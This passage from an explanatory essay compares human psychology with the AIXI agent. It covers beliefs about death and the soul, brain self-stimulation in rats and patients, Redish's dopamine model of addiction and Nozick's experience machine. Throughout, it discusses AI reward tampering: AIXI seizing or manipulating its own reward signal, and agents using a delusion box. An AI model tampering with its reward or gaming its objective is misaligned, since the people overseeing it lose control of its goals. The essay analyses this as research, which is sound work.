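Adults can hold both views too. Astuti and Harris (2008), in *Understanding mortality and the life of the ancestors*, studied the Vezo of Madagascar, who believe in powerful ancestors. Seven-year-olds consistently said that bodily and mental processes end at death. Older children and adults mostly agreed, but when the story they heard mentioned the ancestors instead of the corpse, they were more likely to say that some mental processes continue. Adults did this more than children. The Vezo seem to understand death as an end first and learn about survival later.

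Learning doesn't easily explain why people in so many places expect the same abilities to survive. *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs* describes a study of more than 10,000 people in 24 countries, modelled on the grandparent story. Participants judged, for example, whether a dead grandmother could still be hungry or still love Bill. They thought mental states were more likely to continue than physical ones. But people could draw this distinction even if they had no special difficulty imagining death, because they know that hunger requires a stomach and can't see any organ that produces love.

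### Are people natural Cartesians?

Some psychologists think the distinction comes from intuitive dualism, an early tendency to treat the mind as separate from the body. For example, according to *The illusion of the mind–body divide is attenuated in males*, people say that a man's thoughts about his wife can persist after his death, and that an exact copy of his body would have his scar but not his knowledge. *The “Hard Problem of Consciousness” Arises from Human Psychology* points out that knowledge is therefore among the traits people think most likely to survive death and least likely to survive copying. A dualist could give both answers consistently, because knowledge that isn't in the body would outlast the body and be missing from a copy of it.

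The evidence that dualism is people's default view is weaker. Barrett and colleagues (2021) asked people in six societies about death. Participants again judged mental abilities more likely to continue than bodily ones, but in every society most participants answered most questions by saying that the ability stops. People can therefore consider mental abilities more likely to continue and still generally believe that death ends everything.

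Barrett and colleagues consider whether people have two separate ways of thinking about one another. When two players jump for a ball and collide, we can predict the collision by thinking of them as physical objects, and their anger by thinking of them as agents. We can switch between these views as we can between two ways of seeing a drawing of a cube. Using both doesn't commit us to believing that a person could exist without their body.

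Michael Barlev and Andrew Shtulman argued in 2021 that widespread belief in spirits and gods does not show that people are inherent dualists, since cultures can teach ideas that go against intuition. In *Mind-Body Dualism as Applied to Supernatural Agents*, on the Cognition and Culture site, Mitch Hodge objects that people normally picture supernatural beings with bodies. He thinks imagining them as minds alone would take considerable mental effort.

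When researchers ask directly, many people reject dualism. *Conceptions about the mind-body problem and their relations to afterlife beliefs* found that the most popular view among survey respondents was that the mind differs from the brain but depends on it. The sample was unusually secular and well educated, with 38.4 per cent belonging to no religious denomination. Respondents who saw the mind as detached from the brain held more afterlife beliefs.

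These studies suggest that people have a mild tendency to see thoughts and feelings as less dependent on the body, which many cultures have developed into an expectation of survival after death. AIXI doesn't acquire its boundary this way, since every AIXI has it, even one that has learned a complete theory of its own chip.

### Does surviving so far make people expect to survive?

AIXI also becomes more confident each time it survives a real danger, because it never gets to observe the dangers that kill it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) described a similar problem for humanity, which they called the anthropic shadow. Suppose a certain kind of catastrophe strikes in a given period with probability $P$, and that observers come through it with probability $Q$. Among worlds that still contain observers, the share with a catastrophe in their past is

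$$\frac{PQ}{PQ + (1-P)}$$

If $P$ is 0.5 and $Q$ is 0.1, this is 0.05/0.55, or about 9 per cent. Observers who estimated the risk from how often surviving worlds had suffered a catastrophe would put it at 9 per cent instead of 50. As $Q$ approaches zero, the share of surviving worlds with a catastrophe in their past also approaches zero, whatever the risk.

Thomas's criticism depends on the claim that observers should count their own survival as evidence. Suppose every catastrophe is fatal, and $P$ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.01. If the observers take their survival for granted, a clean record is no evidence about $P$, because every surviving world has one, and the odds stay even. If they count their survival, the odds become about 2 to 1 in favour of the lower value, because they had a 0.99 chance of surviving if $P$ is 0.01 and a 0.5 chance if it is 0.5.

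AIXI makes the second calculation, so it draws the inference that the anthropic shadow is supposed to undermine and that Thomas defends. The calculation with 2,000 agents showed that this inference is sound if the starting odds are right.

Belief in an afterlife rests on a different inference. A survivor's record is evidence about how often deadly events happen, but not about what happens after one. Someone who expects to go to heaven usually accepts that her body will die, and may expect that to happen soon.

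People don't rely much on their own survival even when estimating their risk of death. Suppose a woman turns 80 and considers only the roughly 29,200 days she has survived. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, would give her about a 1.2 per cent risk of dying in the next year. The actual risk for an American woman of that age is between 4 and 5 per cent. People would reject the lower figure because they know that many other people die in their eighties.

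The survivor's inference is more tempting when the danger is rare. Bensinger gives texting while driving as an example of suicidally stupid behaviour. A driver who has done it a hundred times without crashing has some evidence that it is safe, and doesn't hear from the drivers who died doing it. This supports the part of Zarncke's claim about underestimating danger, but not the part about the afterlife.

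### If people believe in souls, why do they protect their bodies?

According to Wyeth, one reason Hutter gives for not worrying about the anvil problem is that people have long believed in a metaphysical soul and mostly got along fine. On this view, Cartesian dualism need not be a practical problem for AIXI either.

Believers do take care of themselves. V_V pointed out that religious people don't normally drop anvils on their heads to free their minds for a better place. Another commenter, Lumifer, replied that most religions with a heaven forbid suicide. V_V answered that this ban can't explain why believers also wear helmets where heavy objects might fall, go to hospital when sick, and spend a lot of money and effort to stay alive. He suspected that the ban exists to reconcile an official belief that death leads somewhere better with a more effective belief that death is bad.

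Belief in survival can still lead someone into danger. Zarncke recalled a news story about a fraudster who persuaded unhappy people that they would die and wake up in another body. This resembles a case that Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided in 1983. A man had convinced a woman that a new body was waiting for her, and that she only had to insure her life in his favour and then leave her old body in an apparent accident. She followed his instructions but survived, and the court upheld his conviction for attempted murder. She was opposed to suicide but did not think she was attempting it, because she expected her life to continue.

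That is very close to the anvil mistake. It is also rare, and the woman made it only after someone had spent a long time influencing her beliefs.

A commenter on Wyeth's essay gave the pain of injury as another reason why believers in souls stay alive. A second commenter added that people who can't feel pain do things equivalent to dropping an anvil on their heads. They may poke themselves in the eye, walk on an injured foot until it becomes septic, or jump off a roof to impress their friends.

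The medical literature supports this. James Cox and colleagues (2006) traced an inability to feel pain in three families from northern Pakistan to mutations in SCN9A, a gene nerve cells need to transmit pain signals. All six affected children they examined had bitten and injured their lips or tongue in their first years, and some had lost the tip of the tongue. Most had had broken bones or bone infections, which adults noticed only because the child limped or stopped using a limb. The first case the researchers had heard of was a boy who put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals as a street performer. He died shortly before his fourteenth birthday, after jumping off a house roof.

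These children could hurt themselves without a mistaken theory of the self, because they were young and no pain stopped them at the moment of injury. Many people with the condition reach adulthood, often with damaged joints, by learning to check themselves for wounds and to avoid what others tell them is dangerous. Knowledge can therefore do some of what pain does, but less reliably.

The surgeon Paul Brand found the same with adults who had lost sensation through leprosy. His team built gloves and socks with pressure sensors to warn patients before they injured themselves. Patients tended to ignore warning lights and sounds. When the team used electric shocks, patients would switch the device off if they wanted to finish a job. Ordinary pain works partly because people can't turn it off so easily.

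Pain alone isn't enough to prevent self-injury, either. People with Lesch–Nyhan syndrome, a rare genetic disorder, feel pain but compulsively bite their lips and fingers, and many ask others to restrain them.

So Hutter's comparison is weaker than it looks, because pain, fear and watchful parents have protected religious people whatever they believed about their souls, and AIXI has none of these unless engineers supply them. Wyeth agreed that a pain-like signal from damage sensors would be sensible, and noted that engineers could provide it without explaining to AIXI what its body is. But he thought that a sufficiently intelligent agent with a single goal could learn to protect its hardware without pain. The medical cases don't contradict him, since children who can't feel pain don't have a single goal and aren't especially good at foreseeing consequences.

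### What people learn from the deaths of others

Barrett and Behne (2005) asked German children and Shuar children from the Ecuadorian Amazon, aged 3 to 5, about sleeping and dead animals and people. By age 4, children in both cultures understood that a dead creature can no longer act, while a sleeping one can. Barrett and Behne suggest that people evolved a mechanism for telling the two apart because it is wasteful to stay on guard against a dead animal and dangerous to ignore a sleeping one.

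V_V likewise thought that people have an innate concept of being dead and assume it is bad, even though they never experience it, so they only have to learn what can kill them. AIXI has to get all of this from the weights of its programs and from what it observes.

A child can apply the lesson to herself only if she also recognises that she is the same kind of thing as the people who die. Bensinger considers this recognition the decisive difference between people and AIXI, which does not treat itself as one of the machines it observes.

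The commenter matheist doubted that this prevents AIXI from learning, because many people believe that their minds are separate from the physical world and still generalise from others without much trouble, even though no one has a complete model of another person. Cromulented replied that AIXI is structurally unable to believe that it is anything other than Cartesian, which may not be true of people.

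Zarncke's comparison is partly right. AIXI can learn from the fate of other machines that an anvil would cut off its camera images, but it can't conclude that its choices would end too. A believer who expects her body to die and her decisions to continue in heaven is in a similar position. But she can change her mind, and many people have no such belief. In Sweden, 58 per cent of adults say there is definitely or probably no life after death.

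## Do people seize their own reward signals?

The word "wireheading" refers to a wire in the head. In Larry Niven's science fiction, a "wirehead" is addicted to an electric current into the brain's pleasure centre. Niven could draw on real experiments. People who argue about AIXI often compare its tampering to those experiments or to drug addiction.

### Rats and patients with a switch

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send a current through electrodes in certain parts of their brains, some of them hundreds of times an hour. In a later experiment by Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), rats had one hour a day to press for either food or stimulation, and some chose stimulation so often that they ate too little to survive. *Brain stimulation and reward* (1979), a review of 25 years of this research, notes that animals and people sometimes stimulate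 themselves to exhaustion.

The rats began stimulating themselves without planning to. The researchers had connected the lever to the electrode, a rat first pressed the lever more or less by accident, and the current made it more likely to press again. AIXI could work out from a model of the wiring that the lever was worth pressing before ever touching it.

A few people have had switches that let them electrically stimulate their own brains. Heath (1963), in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, describes two such patients and concludes that people will stimulate some brain regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. One patient pressed most often for a current that made him irritable. He felt he was about to recall a memory and kept pressing to bring it into focus.

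*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. She could adjust the current herself, and it produced erotic sensations. According to the paper's account, quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), at worst she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed an ulcer on the finger that turned the dial, and she often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. At times she begged her family to limit her access to it, but each time she soon demanded it back. Portenoy and colleagues concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation.

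AIXI might tamper with the device too, but it would not ask anyone to take it away. The way people and other animals discount delayed rewards may explain her requests. A common formula divides a reward by $1 + kd$, where $d$ is the delay and $k$ is a constant. Suppose $k$ is 1 per day, a session with the stimulator in ten days brings a reward of 4, and skipping it brings a benefit of 10 two days later. Today the session is worth 4/11, or 0.36, and the benefit is worth 10/13, or 0.77, so she asks her family to hide the device. On the tenth day the session is worth 4 and the benefit only 10/3, or 3.3, so she wants the device back. AIXI adds up rewards without discounting them, so it would prefer the benefit on both days.

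### Wanting and liking

Heath's irritable patient shows why it matters what counts as a person's reward signal. Researchers once assumed that dopamine, a chemical that many addictive drugs increase in the brain, signalled pleasure. *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021) describes how Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson tested this by watching rats' faces for expressions of pleasure and disgust. Changing the rats' dopamine affected how strongly a reward reinforced their behaviour but not their expressions, while changing their opioid signals did affect their expressions.

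Berridge and Robinson distinguish "wanting", which drives an animal to seek a reward, from "liking", the pleasure it gets. AIXI uses one number for both, but in people one can change without the other. If pleasure is the human reward signal, someone who wants a drug more each year but enjoys it less hasn't seized the signal, because he is working harder for less of it.

The split also varies between drugs. *Opposite environmental gating of the experienced utility (‘liking’) and decision utility (‘wanting’)* (2019) reviews evidence that a change of setting can have opposite effects on the appeal of heroin and cocaine, in both rats and people. This is hard to explain if every drug works only by raising dopamine.

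### A prediction error that learning cannot cancel

Dopamine may be closer to a teaching signal than to a score. Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues found that dopamine cells fire in a burst when an animal gets an unexpected reward, but not when a cue has already predicted it. This matches a method of machine learning in which an agent corrects its predictions by a fraction of each error. In the simplest case, with a learning rate of 0.1,

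$$V \leftarrow V + 0.1\,\delta, \qquad \delta = R - V$$

where $V$ is the predicted reward, $R$ is the reward that arrives, and $\delta$ is the prediction error. Once $V$ equals $R$, the error is zero and learning stops.

Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, proposed that cocaine and similar drugs produce a dopamine surge $D$ that the brain treats as an error however well it has predicted the drug. In the simple case, the error becomes

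$$\delta = \max(R - V + D,\; D)$$

The error can now never fall below $D$. The table compares a natural reward of 1 with a drug that provides no ordinary reward and a surge of 1:

| Times received | Predicted value of the natural reward | Predicted value of the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 2 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 5 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 10 |

The result depends on the "max". If the surge simply counted as extra reward, the prediction would rise to 1 and stay there, as it does for food. However rewarding the drug is, the values therefore run away only if the surge disrupts learning itself.

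Redish's own simulations used a drug with an ordinary reward of 1 and a surge of only 0.025. With a learning rate of 0.1, the predicted value would reach 1 after about 36 doses, much as it would for a natural reward. It would then rise by only 0.0025 per dose, taking another 400 doses to reach 2. Redish suggests that the ordinary reward explains why people start taking a drug, while the surge explains the slow change to compulsive use.

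In his model, the agent does not always choose the drug, because the chance of choosing an option is proportional to its predicted value. Suppose the alternative is a voucher worth 3. After 20 doses, the drug in the table has a predicted value of 2, so the agent takes it 40 per cent of the time. After 100 doses, the predicted value is 10 and the agent takes it 77 per cent of the time. This may be why programmes that pay people to stay off drugs help some of them, and the model implies that payment should work best early on.

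Redish thought it highly unlikely that values really grow without limit, because the brain adapts to drugs. When he made dopamine 1 per cent less effective after each dose in his model, the values stayed finite. The value of the drug in the table would then level off at about 10.

### Did the predictions hold?

The model's most distinctive prediction is that an effect called blocking should not occur when the reward is a drug. If a light already predicts food perfectly and a tone is then added, an animal learns little about the tone because there is no prediction error left to learn from. In the model, a drug always produces a prediction error, so the animal should learn about the tone even if the light already predicts the drug.

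Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested Redish's model with cocaine in 2007 and found ordinary blocking, contrary to the model. In *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected*, Marks, Kearns and colleagues (2010) trained rats on two levers that gave equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. Redish's model predicts that the remaining lever would gain value, since even a small dose produces a positive prediction error. Redish acknowledges that the results did not fit this prediction.

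Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014) argued in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor* that cocaine was a poor choice for the test. Cocaine keeps dopamine from being cleared but tends to quiet the cells that release it, whereas nicotine increases their bursts. They gave 134 rats either food or nicotine. In the blocking groups, one cue came with the reward for ten days, and then that cue and a second one came with it for four more. In the comparison groups, the first cue never coincided with the reward, so it could not block learning about the second cue. The rats could then press a lever that turned on the second cue.

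With food, the blocking group made 59 per cent of its presses on that lever and the comparison group 69 per cent, so blocking had occurred. With nicotine, the figures were 57 and 55 per cent. The nicotine result fits Redish's prediction that blocking would be absent, but 55 per cent is not reliably different from the 50 per cent expected from random pressing. The comparison rats may have learned almost nothing about the second cue, which would leave nothing to block. The difference between the food and nicotine results was also not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.08).

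Jaffe and colleagues then looked at the seven rats in the nicotine blocking group that had pressed most for the first cue. These rats made 74 per cent of their presses for the second cue, compared with 91 per cent for the first. The drop was not statistically significant, but a test on seven rats could easily miss a real drop. Redish describes the result as exactly what his model predicted, which seems too generous. He also argues that the model may apply only to the minority of animals that lose control over a drug. That is possible, but it doesn't explain why the other animals don't lose control.

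The model does better on a third prediction, that dopamine should surge at both the cue and the drug. Researchers have seen both surges in rats taking cocaine, though in different parts of the same brain region. *Disordered gambling* (2014) describes the results in humans as less clear.

Most rats do not seem to value cocaine above everything else, either. When the number of lever presses required for each reward keeps rising, they will press more times for cocaine than for sweetened water, but Serge Ahmed's laboratory found that the same rats reliably choose the sweet water when they can have only one. Redish thinks the two tests engage different decision systems. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* (2010) offers the simpler explanation that cocaine is a stimulant and repeated doses make a rat press more. When researchers added a ten-minute wait after each reward, rats worked about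 as hard for cocaine as for sweet water. A minority of rats do choose cocaine, and these will also cross an electrified floor to get it.

### What people say about a perfect illusion

Experiments with drugs can't show whether people would choose good experiences over everything else if there were no side effects. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick explored this question by imagining a machine that could give you any experience you liked while you floated in a tank, unaware that it wasn't real. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in, because they want to do things, not just feel as if they were.

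Dan Weijers put a version of the experience machine question to students in a study published in 2014, and 84 per cent refused to plug in. But people may refuse partly because they prefer the life they already have. Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed the question by asking people to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine and could choose to leave. When told that their real life was in a high-security prison, 87 per cent said they would stay. When told that they were really a rich artist in Monaco, half said they would stay. When told only that real life was very different from the one they knew, 46 per cent said they would stay.

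The wording of the question also affects people's answers. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that about three in ten people would plug into the machine, but just over half would take a pill with a similar effect. In another of Weijers's versions, people advised a stranger who already spent half his time in a machine, and 55 per cent recommended the machine.

So the large majority against Nozick's machine overstates how much people value reality. But if they valued only the familiar, De Brigard's neutral version should have produced a large majority for staying, and it didn't. Many people seem to care somewhat about what is actually happening, like an agent that scores the world it models instead of its inputs. These are answers to a hypothetical, and some people may not trust the machine. AIXI's choice would depend only on the rewards it expected from each option.

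### Is addiction a form of reward tampering?

Drugs bypass the normal route to reward. They act directly on the brain, so the sensory receptors don't limit their effect (Schultz, quoted in Hear This Idea's 2020 write-up of an interview with Berridge). Ring and Orseau compare human drug use with their reward-seeking agent's use of the delusion box, but note that the agent can still reason and receive information about the world. They think the agents that must blind themselves to the world to reach their goals resemble people more closely.

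On Redish's model, addiction is also tampering based on a mistaken prediction, whereas AIXI gets the reward it predicted. After some 436 doses, the agent in Redish's simulation predicts a reward of 2 but gets an ordinary reward of 1, and the next dose raises its prediction further. Redish calls addiction "inherently irrational" because this overprediction eventually leads the agent to turn down larger rewards for a smaller one.

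Some researchers dispute that addiction is irrational. In 1988 the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy modelled addicts as people who maximise their satisfaction over time, given that each dose makes the next more valuable. An addict of this kind is much closer to AIXI. *Dopamine and the Neural “Now”* (Lewis, 2011) reviews a book by Gene Heyman, who treats addiction as a choice and not a disease. Heyman points to surveys in which most people who were once dependent on a drug had stopped, usually without treatment. This is good evidence that addicts still respond to reasons. But Becker and Murphy's model does not fit Portenoy's patient, because a consistent planner would not need her family to hide the stimulator.

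Addicts plan as well as act from habit. Researchers can distinguish the two in rats by making a reward unpleasant. A rat with little training at pressing a lever for cheese stops pressing once cheese has made it sick, while a rat with long training keeps pressing. Several drugs seem to speed up this shift to habit. But as Redish points out, someone who robs a shop to buy drugs isn't following a well-practised routine. He and two colleagues argued in *Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process* (2008) that a decision-making system can fail in many ways that lead to drug use. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* (2025) goes further and suggests that models of addiction as a brain disorder driven by prediction errors may not match addicts' experience.

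Some of the commenters who disputed Bensinger's account of AIXI think these differences are secondary. In their view, any agent that learns from reward may find ways to get it that its reward system wasn't meant to encourage, and people do this all the time, for example by using contraception or chasing the measures by which others judge them. Gambling supports this view, because it can become an addiction without any drug. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* (2021) also supports it, by describing a simulated agent whose prediction error stays large even though nothing acts on its dopamine. This happens because the agent keeps an outdated representation of its situation, formed when it always gave in to temptation.

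The commenters are right that both problems arise because a physical signal stands in for something else but can have other causes. But contraception and gambling are closer to reward hacking than to tampering, because the pleasure still arrives through the senses. The rats, the patients and Redish's simulated addict are better examples of Turner's point, that reward strengthens whatever came before it, than of AIXI's planning.

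A person who knows what heroin does can refuse to try it because she doesn't want to become someone who wants it. Addicts can ask others to restrict them, and in some studies, vividly imagining future events made people discount the future less and use fewer drugs. These methods can work because people have aims that the drug has not replaced, whereas AIXI's only aim is reward.
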